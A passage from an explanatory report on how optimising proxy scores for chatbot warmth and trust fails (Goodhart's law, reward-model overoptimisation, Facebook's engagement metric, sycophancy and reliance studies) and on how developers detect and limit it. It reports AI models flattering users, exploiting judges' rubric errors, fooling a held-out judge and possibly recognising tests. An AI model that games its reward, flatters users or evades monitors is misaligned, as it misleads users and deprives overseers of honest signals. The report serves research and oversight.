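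### Selecting for errors

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Let each reply's score be the sum of its true warmth and an error:

score = quality + error

If quality and error are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero with a variance of 1, about one reply in 60 will score 3 or more. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of a reply's score. A reply that scores exactly 3 therefore has an expected quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5.

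If the variances differ, the formula is:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The fraction is the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, a reply that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4.

Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues observe that if regressional Goodhart were the only mechanism, further optimisation would never make things worse, though it would achieve less than the scores suggested. A developer who knows how reliable the scores are can also discount them accordingly, which helps explain why *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to overcome.

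The calculation is less reassuring if a few errors are very large. Suppose one reply in 1,000 also contains a phrase that the classifier misreads, which adds 10 to the score. The expected quality is still 1.5 for a reply that scores 3, and about 2.4 for one that scores 6. But a reply that scores 10 almost certainly contains the phrase, and its expected quality is 0, no better than a reply picked at random. A developer who chooses the best of 20 replies will seldom see the phrase, but a model trained on the score for long enough may learn to use it in every reply.

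El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of optimising a measure depends critically on how common very large errors in the measure are. They call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it harms that goal.

### Leaving out a quality

A measure can also fail because it omits something that matters. Suppose the value of a chatbot's replies depends on agreeableness, a, and candour, c, but the developer measures only agreeableness. The model has 10 units of effort to divide between them, so c = 10 − a, and the value is:

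value = √a + √c

The square roots mean that each extra unit of either quality adds less than the one before.

| Agreeableness (measured) | Candour (not measured) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The model starts out too blunt, so optimising the measure helps at first. When a is 1, moving a little effort from candour to agreeableness adds three times as much value as it removes. The gain and the loss are equal when a is 5, and any further shift does more harm than good. A developer cannot detect this change from the measure alone, because it rises steadily from 1 to 10. A developer who checked the replies when a was 5 would have good evidence that the measure worked, and might well continue optimising it.

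Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If the objective omitted candour, for example, the robot could keep giving up any candour that remained and use the freed resources to raise its score.

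A second theorem addresses how large the loss can be, since low levels of the omitted attributes are not necessarily a disaster. It requires that the achievable states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this excludes worlds in which endless gains in one attribute can make up for endless losses in another. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually lowers the value to the person below any given level. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit without such a loss.

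In the chatbot example, the value never falls below 3.16 because candour cannot go below zero. The loss could be greater if the model went from keeping quiet about a user's mistake to lying about it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose a feed starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a value of 16. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a value of 20. A ranker that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a value of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

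These conditions are strict. Better training may make a model both more agreeable and more candid, so there need not be a trade-off between them until the model reaches the limit of its abilities. Companies also stop optimising at some point. The theorem still explains how a system can improve for a long time and then get worse without any change to its objective.

An objective can include everything of value and still go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that even a slight reward for the means can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a chatbot earns 100 points for solving a user's problem, after which the user has no reason to come back for 50 days. Because return visits usually go with good service, the developer adds 5 points for each day the user returns. A chatbot that solves the problem immediately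 then earns about 2 points a day, while one that keeps the user coming back every day without solving it earns 5.

### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how far a language model's output can be optimised for a reward model's score before the results get worse. Using people would have required a huge number of judgements, so the researchers treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models as proxies on most of those comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model's output for a proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest.

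The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the model kept the best of n responses, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the optimised model's responses differ statistically from the original model's. The constant α sets how steeply the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish. The score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

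Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold scores mainly to extremal Goodhart. They give the example of a reward model that is trained only on cases where longer answers are better, and then gives higher scores to ever longer ones. They warn that the pattern may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models in their experiments could not do.

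The experiment does not capture how people's judgements can differ from what they really want, a gap that matters a great deal for trust and warmth. The gold model was correct by definition, so the results concern only the difference between a reward model and the judgements it learned from. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A larger reward model trained on the same feedback would have predicted the raters' approval more accurately, but the raters would still have been approving a hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.

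Later work found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Response quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the truth, again followed the reinforcement-learning formula. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. A developer would need such a law to decide how many ratings to pay for.

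### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook put a social quality into its feed's objective. Engagement had been falling, and in December 2017 the company quickly drew up plans for a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The following month, the head of News Feed announced that the feed would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*).

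The metric gave points for each interaction and accounted for how the people involved were connected. The weights in the table come from *How Facebook Fills the Feed* and from KEYT, a Californian broadcaster that carried CNN's account of the internal documents.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Response to an event invitation | 15 |
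| Text comment | 15 to 30 |

Facebook based the weights partly on experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual. It used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflected how well an interaction encouraged people to post. That was an understandable aim for a company with falling engagement, but a strange definition of "meaningful", since an insult can also provoke someone into posting again.

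Facebook gave a post at least 150 points for ten comments, as many as it gave for 150 likes, whether the commenters were congratulating a friend or arguing about race. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook gave reaction emojis five times the weight of a like because it took a reaction as a sign that the post had made a greater emotional impression. All the emojis had the same weight, so an angry face counted as much as a heart.

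In late 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral and that this encouraged publishers to produce more of them. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the *Wall Street Journal* describe his example, a BuzzFeed post about things white people say. It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone.

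Facebook's researchers found similar problems. In a 2019 report, they wrote that political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India had complained that the change "forced them to skew negative" in their posts, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. Another internal study that year found that angry, laughing and surprised reactions were more common on misinformation and on toxic or low-quality posts about public affairs than on other posts about public affairs or health. By September 2020, Facebook had cut the value of reaction emojis to between 0 and 2 points.

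Facebook defended the 2018 change and blamed partisan divisions on history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. This is a fair answer to the claim that the ranking created those divisions, and the 2020 experiments, in which a newest-first feed had no detectable effect on polarization, lend it some support. But it does not address the narrower complaint that publishers and parties had changed what they posted. Most of the evidence for that complaint comes from the publishers and parties themselves, who had reasons to blame Facebook, so it cannot show how much of the change in tone the metric caused.

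### Flattery and trust

A chatbot can earn more trust by flattering its users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

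Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effects of sycophancy. In two, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had made the chatbot either sycophantic or critical.

After the real discussions, participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than other participants did. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

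Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic models' replies 9% to 15% higher. In the imagined-conflict experiment that varied the reply's tone, and in the real discussions, they also rated these models 6% to 9% higher on a trust questionnaire and were 13% more likely to say they would return. The questionnaire scores were higher for both competence and integrity. Some participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". A developer who used any of these ratings to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologize.

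The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The experiments also did not train a model on the ratings, so they show which way the ratings would push a model but not how far.

### Training models to be warmer

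One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied the tone of the replies separately from the verdict. A warmer, more human tone had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right or their willingness to make amends. But training a model to sound warm can also change the content of its answers.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning, then trained the models on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the models sounded warmer afterwards.

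The warmer models gave more wrong answers to factual questions. Before the training, error rates on the four tests ranged from 4% to 35%. The training raised them by these amounts on average:

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tests and models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30, but 7.4 better describes the results for ordinary questions. The increase was 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a mistaken belief. In the paper's illustration, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

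To check whether any retraining would have this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

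Part of the result may follow from how the researchers defined warmth. Their warm style included "validating language", and a model that learns to validate users may well learn to agree with their mistakes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because errors also increased when users had not stated any belief. The models learned by imitating examples rather than by optimising a warmth score, so the experiment does not directly test what happens when a measure is over-optimised, but it does show that candour and accuracy can suffer when developers train for warmth alone. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer would have this effect.

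### Why contested qualities are more exposed

Ibrahim and colleagues could count errors because they chose questions with verifiable answers. Anyone can look up whether a chatbot is wrong to agree that Nice is the capital of France, but no reference book can settle whether "You did what's right for you" is true when the chatbot says it to someone after a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues used the Reddit forum's verdict as a standard, and acknowledge that it may reflect the norms of a particular population. Without an accepted standard, a developer can see the measure rise for months and have nothing to check it against.

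Disagreement among raters can also hide the problem. Suppose some raters begin to find a chatbot's replies ingratiating. They may have noticed that the model expresses too much sympathy, or they may always have preferred a cooler manner. A developer who has learned to respect differences between raters could attribute the complaints to taste even when the model's replies have become too sympathetic.

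The system can also change the people who rate it. Unlike the result of 7 × 8, a user's idea of good advice can change in response to a model's answers. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became surer of themselves after talking to a sycophantic model. Someone who is sure of being right will probably rate a candid reply lower next time, and a model trained on that rating would become more sycophantic still. Each participant had only one conversation, and the experiments did not test this loop. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's training before the April 2025 update came from the people the chatbot was advising.

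People who read insults in a feed every day may stop noticing the mild ones. If they then label posts for a hostility classifier, the feed's measured hostility will fall even though the posts have not changed.

### When a proxy holds up

Optimising an imperfect proxy often works, at least for a while. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score improved before it declined. Jia and colleagues reduced animosity about as much with GPT-4's scores as with human coders' scores, even though GPT-4 made mistakes.

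A proxy is more likely to keep tracking a quality under optimisation if very large errors are rare, because the highest scores then still go to good items. Mild optimisation also helps. A ranker that reorders a few hundred existing posts will exploit fewer of a classifier's mistakes than a model that can write anything and trains on the score for weeks. The proxy should also cover the qualities that compete with the one it measures, such as candour in a chatbot trained for agreeableness. It should be hard to raise the score without improving the quality, and the system should not be able to influence the people who supply the ratings.

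A proxy can agree closely with the true goal in ordinary cases and still be catastrophic to optimise. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that such a proxy can exist for any amount of misspecification, however small. But the proxy in the proof is artificial, and according to the paper, most natural proxies are probably well aligned if they meet a strict enough condition. The result also relies on people comparing the proxy with the true goal across a spread of situations. If they compared the two at the worst possible outcome, no proxy that agreed with the goal there could be totally catastrophic. A developer who tests a warmth classifier only on typical replies therefore leaves out the worst outcomes, where agreement matters most.

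The hostility score in Jia and colleagues' experiments met most of these conditions, because it was used to reorder existing posts whose writers did not know about it. A chatbot trained on its users' trust ratings meets very few of them, because it writes its own replies and can easily raise its score by flattering the users who rate it.

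## Detecting and limiting the departure

A developer who trains a chatbot on a score for warmth or trust should expect the score to become misleading at some point. To prepare, the developer can keep a second measure out of training, study users' lives outside the product, limit how hard the system optimises the score, and decide beforehand what evidence would make them stop using it.

### Keep a second measure out of training

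The developer scores the same replies with two measures. The trained measure supplies the reward, and staff use the held-out measure only to monitor training.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, recorded what happens to the two scores. They trained language models to answer medical questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to each question. A cheap language model acted as judge and decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was:

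reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one from another company graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the model was receiving about 98% of the available reward on its training questions, but the stronger judge rated its answers lower than at step 240. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

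The developer should look for the point where the curves diverge, with one falling while the other rises, because a constant bias cannot cause this. If one judge is always 20 points more generous than the other, the curves will be parallel, so a gap alone is not a warning. Yang and colleagues accept that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the model changes, so they checked which criteria the weaker judge was wrongly crediting. These errors pointed to formulaic shortcuts, such as a tidy summary that the judge counted as good organization regardless of the content.

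Checks need to be frequent because a model can find a weakness quickly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began to exploit six of them between 68 and 478 steps into training, and never exploited the other two. A developer who checked every 20 steps would have three readings before the first exploit began, while one who checked every 500 would have none until all six had begun.

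The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much as the cheaper one, so a developer would normally use it only on a sample. If the sample has 300 replies, each rated good or bad, the standard error of the share rated good is at most 2.9 percentage points. A two-point fall from one check to the next is therefore weak evidence of a real decline, but a fall that continues over several checks deserves attention.

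### How models exploit written rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked the credit that a training judge gave a model for criteria it had just learned to satisfy. They had three stronger models from different companies grade the same answers, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. With a weak training judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

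The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three groups of similar size. The judge had given credit for meeting only part of a requirement, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a remark on the right topic that did not make the required point. If a rubric for warmth requires a reply to acknowledge the user's particular worry and offer practical help, a model could learn that "that sounds really hard" is enough to get the credit.

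A better judge cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even after training with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that did not use it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers improved mostly in completeness and became less accurate, concise and relevant. A developer therefore needs one held-out measure that applies the rubric more strictly and another that ignores it. For warmth, it would also be sensible to test factual accuracy with sad users, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors with them.

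A model can also fool a held-out judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a model trained with judges that reason before grading also fooled the stronger judge meant to detect exploitation. Two language models may share weaknesses, so at least one held-out measure should use a different method, such as evaluation by human readers.

### Measure outcomes later and outside the product

Ratings of individual replies miss harm that builds up gradually. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* summarises research on cases where each reply passes a safety check but months of replies do damage. The people affected often cannot report the damage while it is happening.

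An experiment at the University of British Columbia shows why the timing of measurement matters. Researchers assigned 300 first-semester students to text another student, talk to a chatbot instructed to be a supportive friend, or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. *Can AI fix loneliness?* in The Indian Express reports that loneliness fell by 9% among those who texted a student, but by only 2% among those who used the chatbot or the journal. One of the researchers said people feel better immediately after an interaction. A developer who asked users how they felt at the end of each chat would have recorded that improvement and concluded the chatbot was working.

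The best way for a developer to measure later outcomes is to keep a random group of users on the old version for several months, then ask them and the users of the new version about their lives. OpenAI's researchers argue that people should know about and agree to experiments on their emotional well-being, so both groups would have to be volunteers.

### The 2025 studies of emotional use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025. For the first, Phang and colleagues ran classifiers on millions of conversations from OpenAI's own usage data to detect 25 emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They also collected 4,076 survey replies and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months.

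For most of these heavy users, the cues appeared rarely or never. The cues were concentrated in the top tenth, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Most users' behaviour changed little over the period, but a few showed more cues. OpenAI could not tell whether the model or something in those users' lives was responsible. An average over all users would have hidden this group, so a developer should report results for the heaviest users separately.

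*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomised trial, in full. Researchers from both organisations recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or self-chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

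On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, after adjusting for their answers at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, which is another reason not to maximise a trust score.

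The voice versions appeared to do better than text on loneliness and dependence, but only when the researchers compared people who had used the chatbot for the same length of time. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking. The trial also first measured dependence after a week of use, so it could not detect any change in dependence during that week.

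### OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company looks for signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", or at the expense of the user's well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users (150,000 of every 100 million) and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened attachment.

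These are the company's own figures, and it warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 15 users in 10,000 show the signs, a classifier that finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 500 of the others would flag about 35 people, 20 of them wrongly.

The rarity also limits what a trial can detect. At a rate of 0.15%, only one or two of the 981 people in the 2025 trial would have shown such signs. A developer would need about 16,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate at the usual 5% significance level.

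OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental-health topics. If they approved of about half the replies, their agreement after correcting for chance was only about 0.42 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. They judged the model's replies and did not diagnose its users, so their agreement does not support the 0.15% estimate.

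OpenAI trained its model to respond better in conversations involving emotional reliance and added emotional reliance to its standard tests before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score for acceptable replies on a set of difficult conversations rose from 0.507 in August 2025 to 0.976 in October. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the definition, trained the model to follow it and recruited the clinicians. The results also cover only the model's replies, so they don't show whether users became less dependent.

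### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI now also tests its models with simulated users who respond to them over a long conversation. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on the August update, gives a score of 0.961 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.989 for the previous version. The share of replies that broke the policy therefore rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, though OpenAI regards the two versions as comparable on this test. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

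*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated analysis on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from December 2025 and found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. This figure cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's because it is a share of conversations and measures vulnerability, not reliance. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice.

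Figures from outside the companies are more worrying but no easier to interpret. In an April 2026 survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 36% said that patients had become dependent on a chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. A psychologist with 50 patients might say so because of just one, and people in therapy are not typical users. Researchers also disagree about what to call the problem. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no proof of true attachment or addiction.

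*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users completed the second survey, and the study did not randomly assign people to use the service, so the result is weak evidence of causation.

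*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most informative independent study, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 on the study's scale, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after people had gone back to using AI. People who took the longer break also spent more time with others, partly because they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to the chatbot.

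The effect was small, and the trial was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* adds that only 500 people completed the final survey, that more of the control group dropped out, and that general well-being did not change. If the finding holds up, the developers' measures have a gap. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, and a classifier that checks conversations for affection or distress would detect neither in a request to fix a spreadsheet, even if the user would otherwise have asked a colleague.

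### Limit the optimisation

Detection works better if the system moves away from its starting point slowly. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, a standard part of training on a reward model, serves this purpose:

reward used in training = r − β × log(P_new / P_start)

Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, P_new is the probability that the model in training would write that reply, and P_start is the probability that the starting model would. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model in training is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain flattering reply. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the penalty is about 0.69. Training will still favour the reply if flattery adds 2 points to r, but not if it adds 0.5.

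The penalty measures how unusual a reply is for the starting model, not how harmful it is. If that model opened one reply in 20 with a compliment, the penalty for always doing so would be only about 0.3. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that developers should penalize changes in the situations a system brings about, not just in its choice of actions. For a chatbot, that might mean penalizing a shift towards much longer conversations.

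Early stopping means keeping the version of the model from the point where the held-out measure peaked. In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% over the last 200 steps. The measure used for training cannot identify that peak. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main training runs, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end.

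Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three outside judges' score. The method shows when a model has stopped learning from the rubric, so it is unlikely to reveal that the rubric leaves out candour.

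Developers can also train several reward models and use only the lowest score. Suppose three models rate a flattering reply 9, 8 and 3, and a candid one 6, 6 and 5. The flattering reply wins on the average, by 6.7 to 5.7, but the candid one wins on the lowest score, by 5 to 3. Coste and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that this rule nearly eliminated the decline in quality when a system picked the best of many replies. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that combining models reduces exploitation of their errors but does not end it, because models trained on the same data make some of the same mistakes, such as scoring flattery highly when all the raters liked it.

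Yang and colleagues' method has a similar purpose but needs only one judge. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria so that no single shortcut would always earn a reward. For their largest model, this raised the scores the stronger judge gave late in training by up to 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. Scores still fell from their peak. On science questions they fell by 16 to 18 points, compared with 21.5 without the method. Stopping training at the peak without the method would have produced a better model than training to the end with it.

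The developer can change the goal itself by adding a ceiling, such as giving no credit for warmth above a certain level, or a floor, such as requiring factual accuracy to stay at least as high as before. In the earlier example of agreeableness and candour, a ceiling of 5 on agreeableness would have stopped the model at the best mixture. A ceiling of 9 would have left the model no better than at the start, so the developer needs a held-out measure to choose the level. Moskovitz and colleagues tried such limits in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), placing them near the point where further increases in each score stopped helping.

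OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance also use a threshold, since a reply either breaks the policy or does not. A threshold suits this quality because a model that discouraged attachment as much as possible would be cold to everybody. But a ceiling does not control how the model reaches it, and flattery may be the easiest way. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much stronger for early stopping and for varying the rubric than for lowest-score rules or ceilings, and most of it concerns medical and scientific answers rather than warmth.

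### Decide in advance when to withdraw the measure

By the time a measure fails, a team may have spent months improving it and may have promised results to managers. It is then tempting to explain away a bad finding. The developer should therefore write down before training which findings would end the measure's use, and who has the authority to act on them. For a warmth score, the rules might look like this, with invented thresholds:

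| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The held-out score is below its peak at three checks in a row | Stop training and go back to the version at the peak |
| Errors with sad users rise by more than 2 percentage points | Remove the warmth score from the reward |
| After three months, users are more dependent than a random group on the old version | Withdraw the new version and the score |
| Human coders agree on fewer than 70% of replies | Rewrite the definition before using the score again |

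The rules also need to settle in advance which result counts when the evidence conflicts. In August 2026, OpenAI's simulated conversations showed a statistically significant decline in how well its new model handled self-harm, from 0.967 to 0.901, but its experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference. Releasing it may have been reasonable, because the simulations are deliberately extreme, but experiments with real users can easily miss rare events.

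Withdrawing a measure can hurt people who have grown used to its effects. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts about two chatbots whose makers had changed them. After OpenAI replaced a warmer model with GPT-5 in August 2025, the share of negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%, and some users wrote as if they had lost a friend. Their grief is a reason to give notice and make changes gradually, but it does not show that the warmer model was good for them, and people who post on such forums are not typical users.

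### When releases depend on the held-out measure

If a company refuses to release any model that does badly on a held-out measure, staff will try to improve the result, and the measure becomes a target even if nobody trains on it. Suppose quality and error each have a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, and a team tests 20 versions and releases the one with the highest score. That version will score about 2.6 above the average, and about half of that difference will be error.

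The objection is correct, but choosing among 20 versions optimizes a measure far less than training does. The developer can reduce this optimization further by testing fewer versions and by reserving one measure for a final check after choosing a version.

Rotating tests also helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company built some of its tests after training and retired others because recent models scored too close to the maximum. In one test of resistance to manipulation, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. Scores on old and new tests are hard to compare, so a developer should run both tests on the same model before dropping the old one.

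New test questions do not fix gaps in the definition used to grade the answers. If a policy on emotional reliance overlooks an office worker who no longer talks to colleagues, grading new conversations by that policy will miss the problem too. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI looks for cases where its model reasons about how it will be graded, and warns that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

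Outside auditors can define the quality differently and ask different questions. Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six leading models on role plays developed with clinicians, including 300 about suicide and others about eating disorders. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but did worse when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation, according to Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks*. Such an audit is less useful if developers can train on the questions, or if they choose the auditor and decide what to publish.

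Measures of users' lives are the hardest to game, because a developer cannot raise them by rewording replies to suit a judge. They are also slow and expensive, and a company that waits three months for each result will have released another model by then. Independent researchers can do some of this work without the company's permission, as Zhao and colleagues did by recruiting ChatGPT users themselves. But only the developer can randomly assign different versions of a chatbot to tens of thousands of volunteers, which is the scale needed to study a condition that affects 0.15% of users.

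## Leaving the quality to human judgement

Courts judge whether somebody took reasonable care, and managers judge which of their staff are dependable, by looking at what happened rather than calculating a score. A developer can likewise leave trust and warmth out of the objective, describe them in words, and ask people whether a new model fits the description.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, a generally worded norm that somebody has to apply case by case. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in when people work out what the law requires. Legislators decide this for a rule before anyone acts, but a court decides it for a standard afterwards, so drivers have to guess in the meantime. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, which makes it worthwhile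 when the same situation comes up often.

For a chatbot, this argument supports both rules and judgement. With hundreds of millions of users, even an unusual request comes up thousands of times, which favours rules. But requests for comfort after a quarrel differ in their details, and whether a candid reply would be kind depends on those details.

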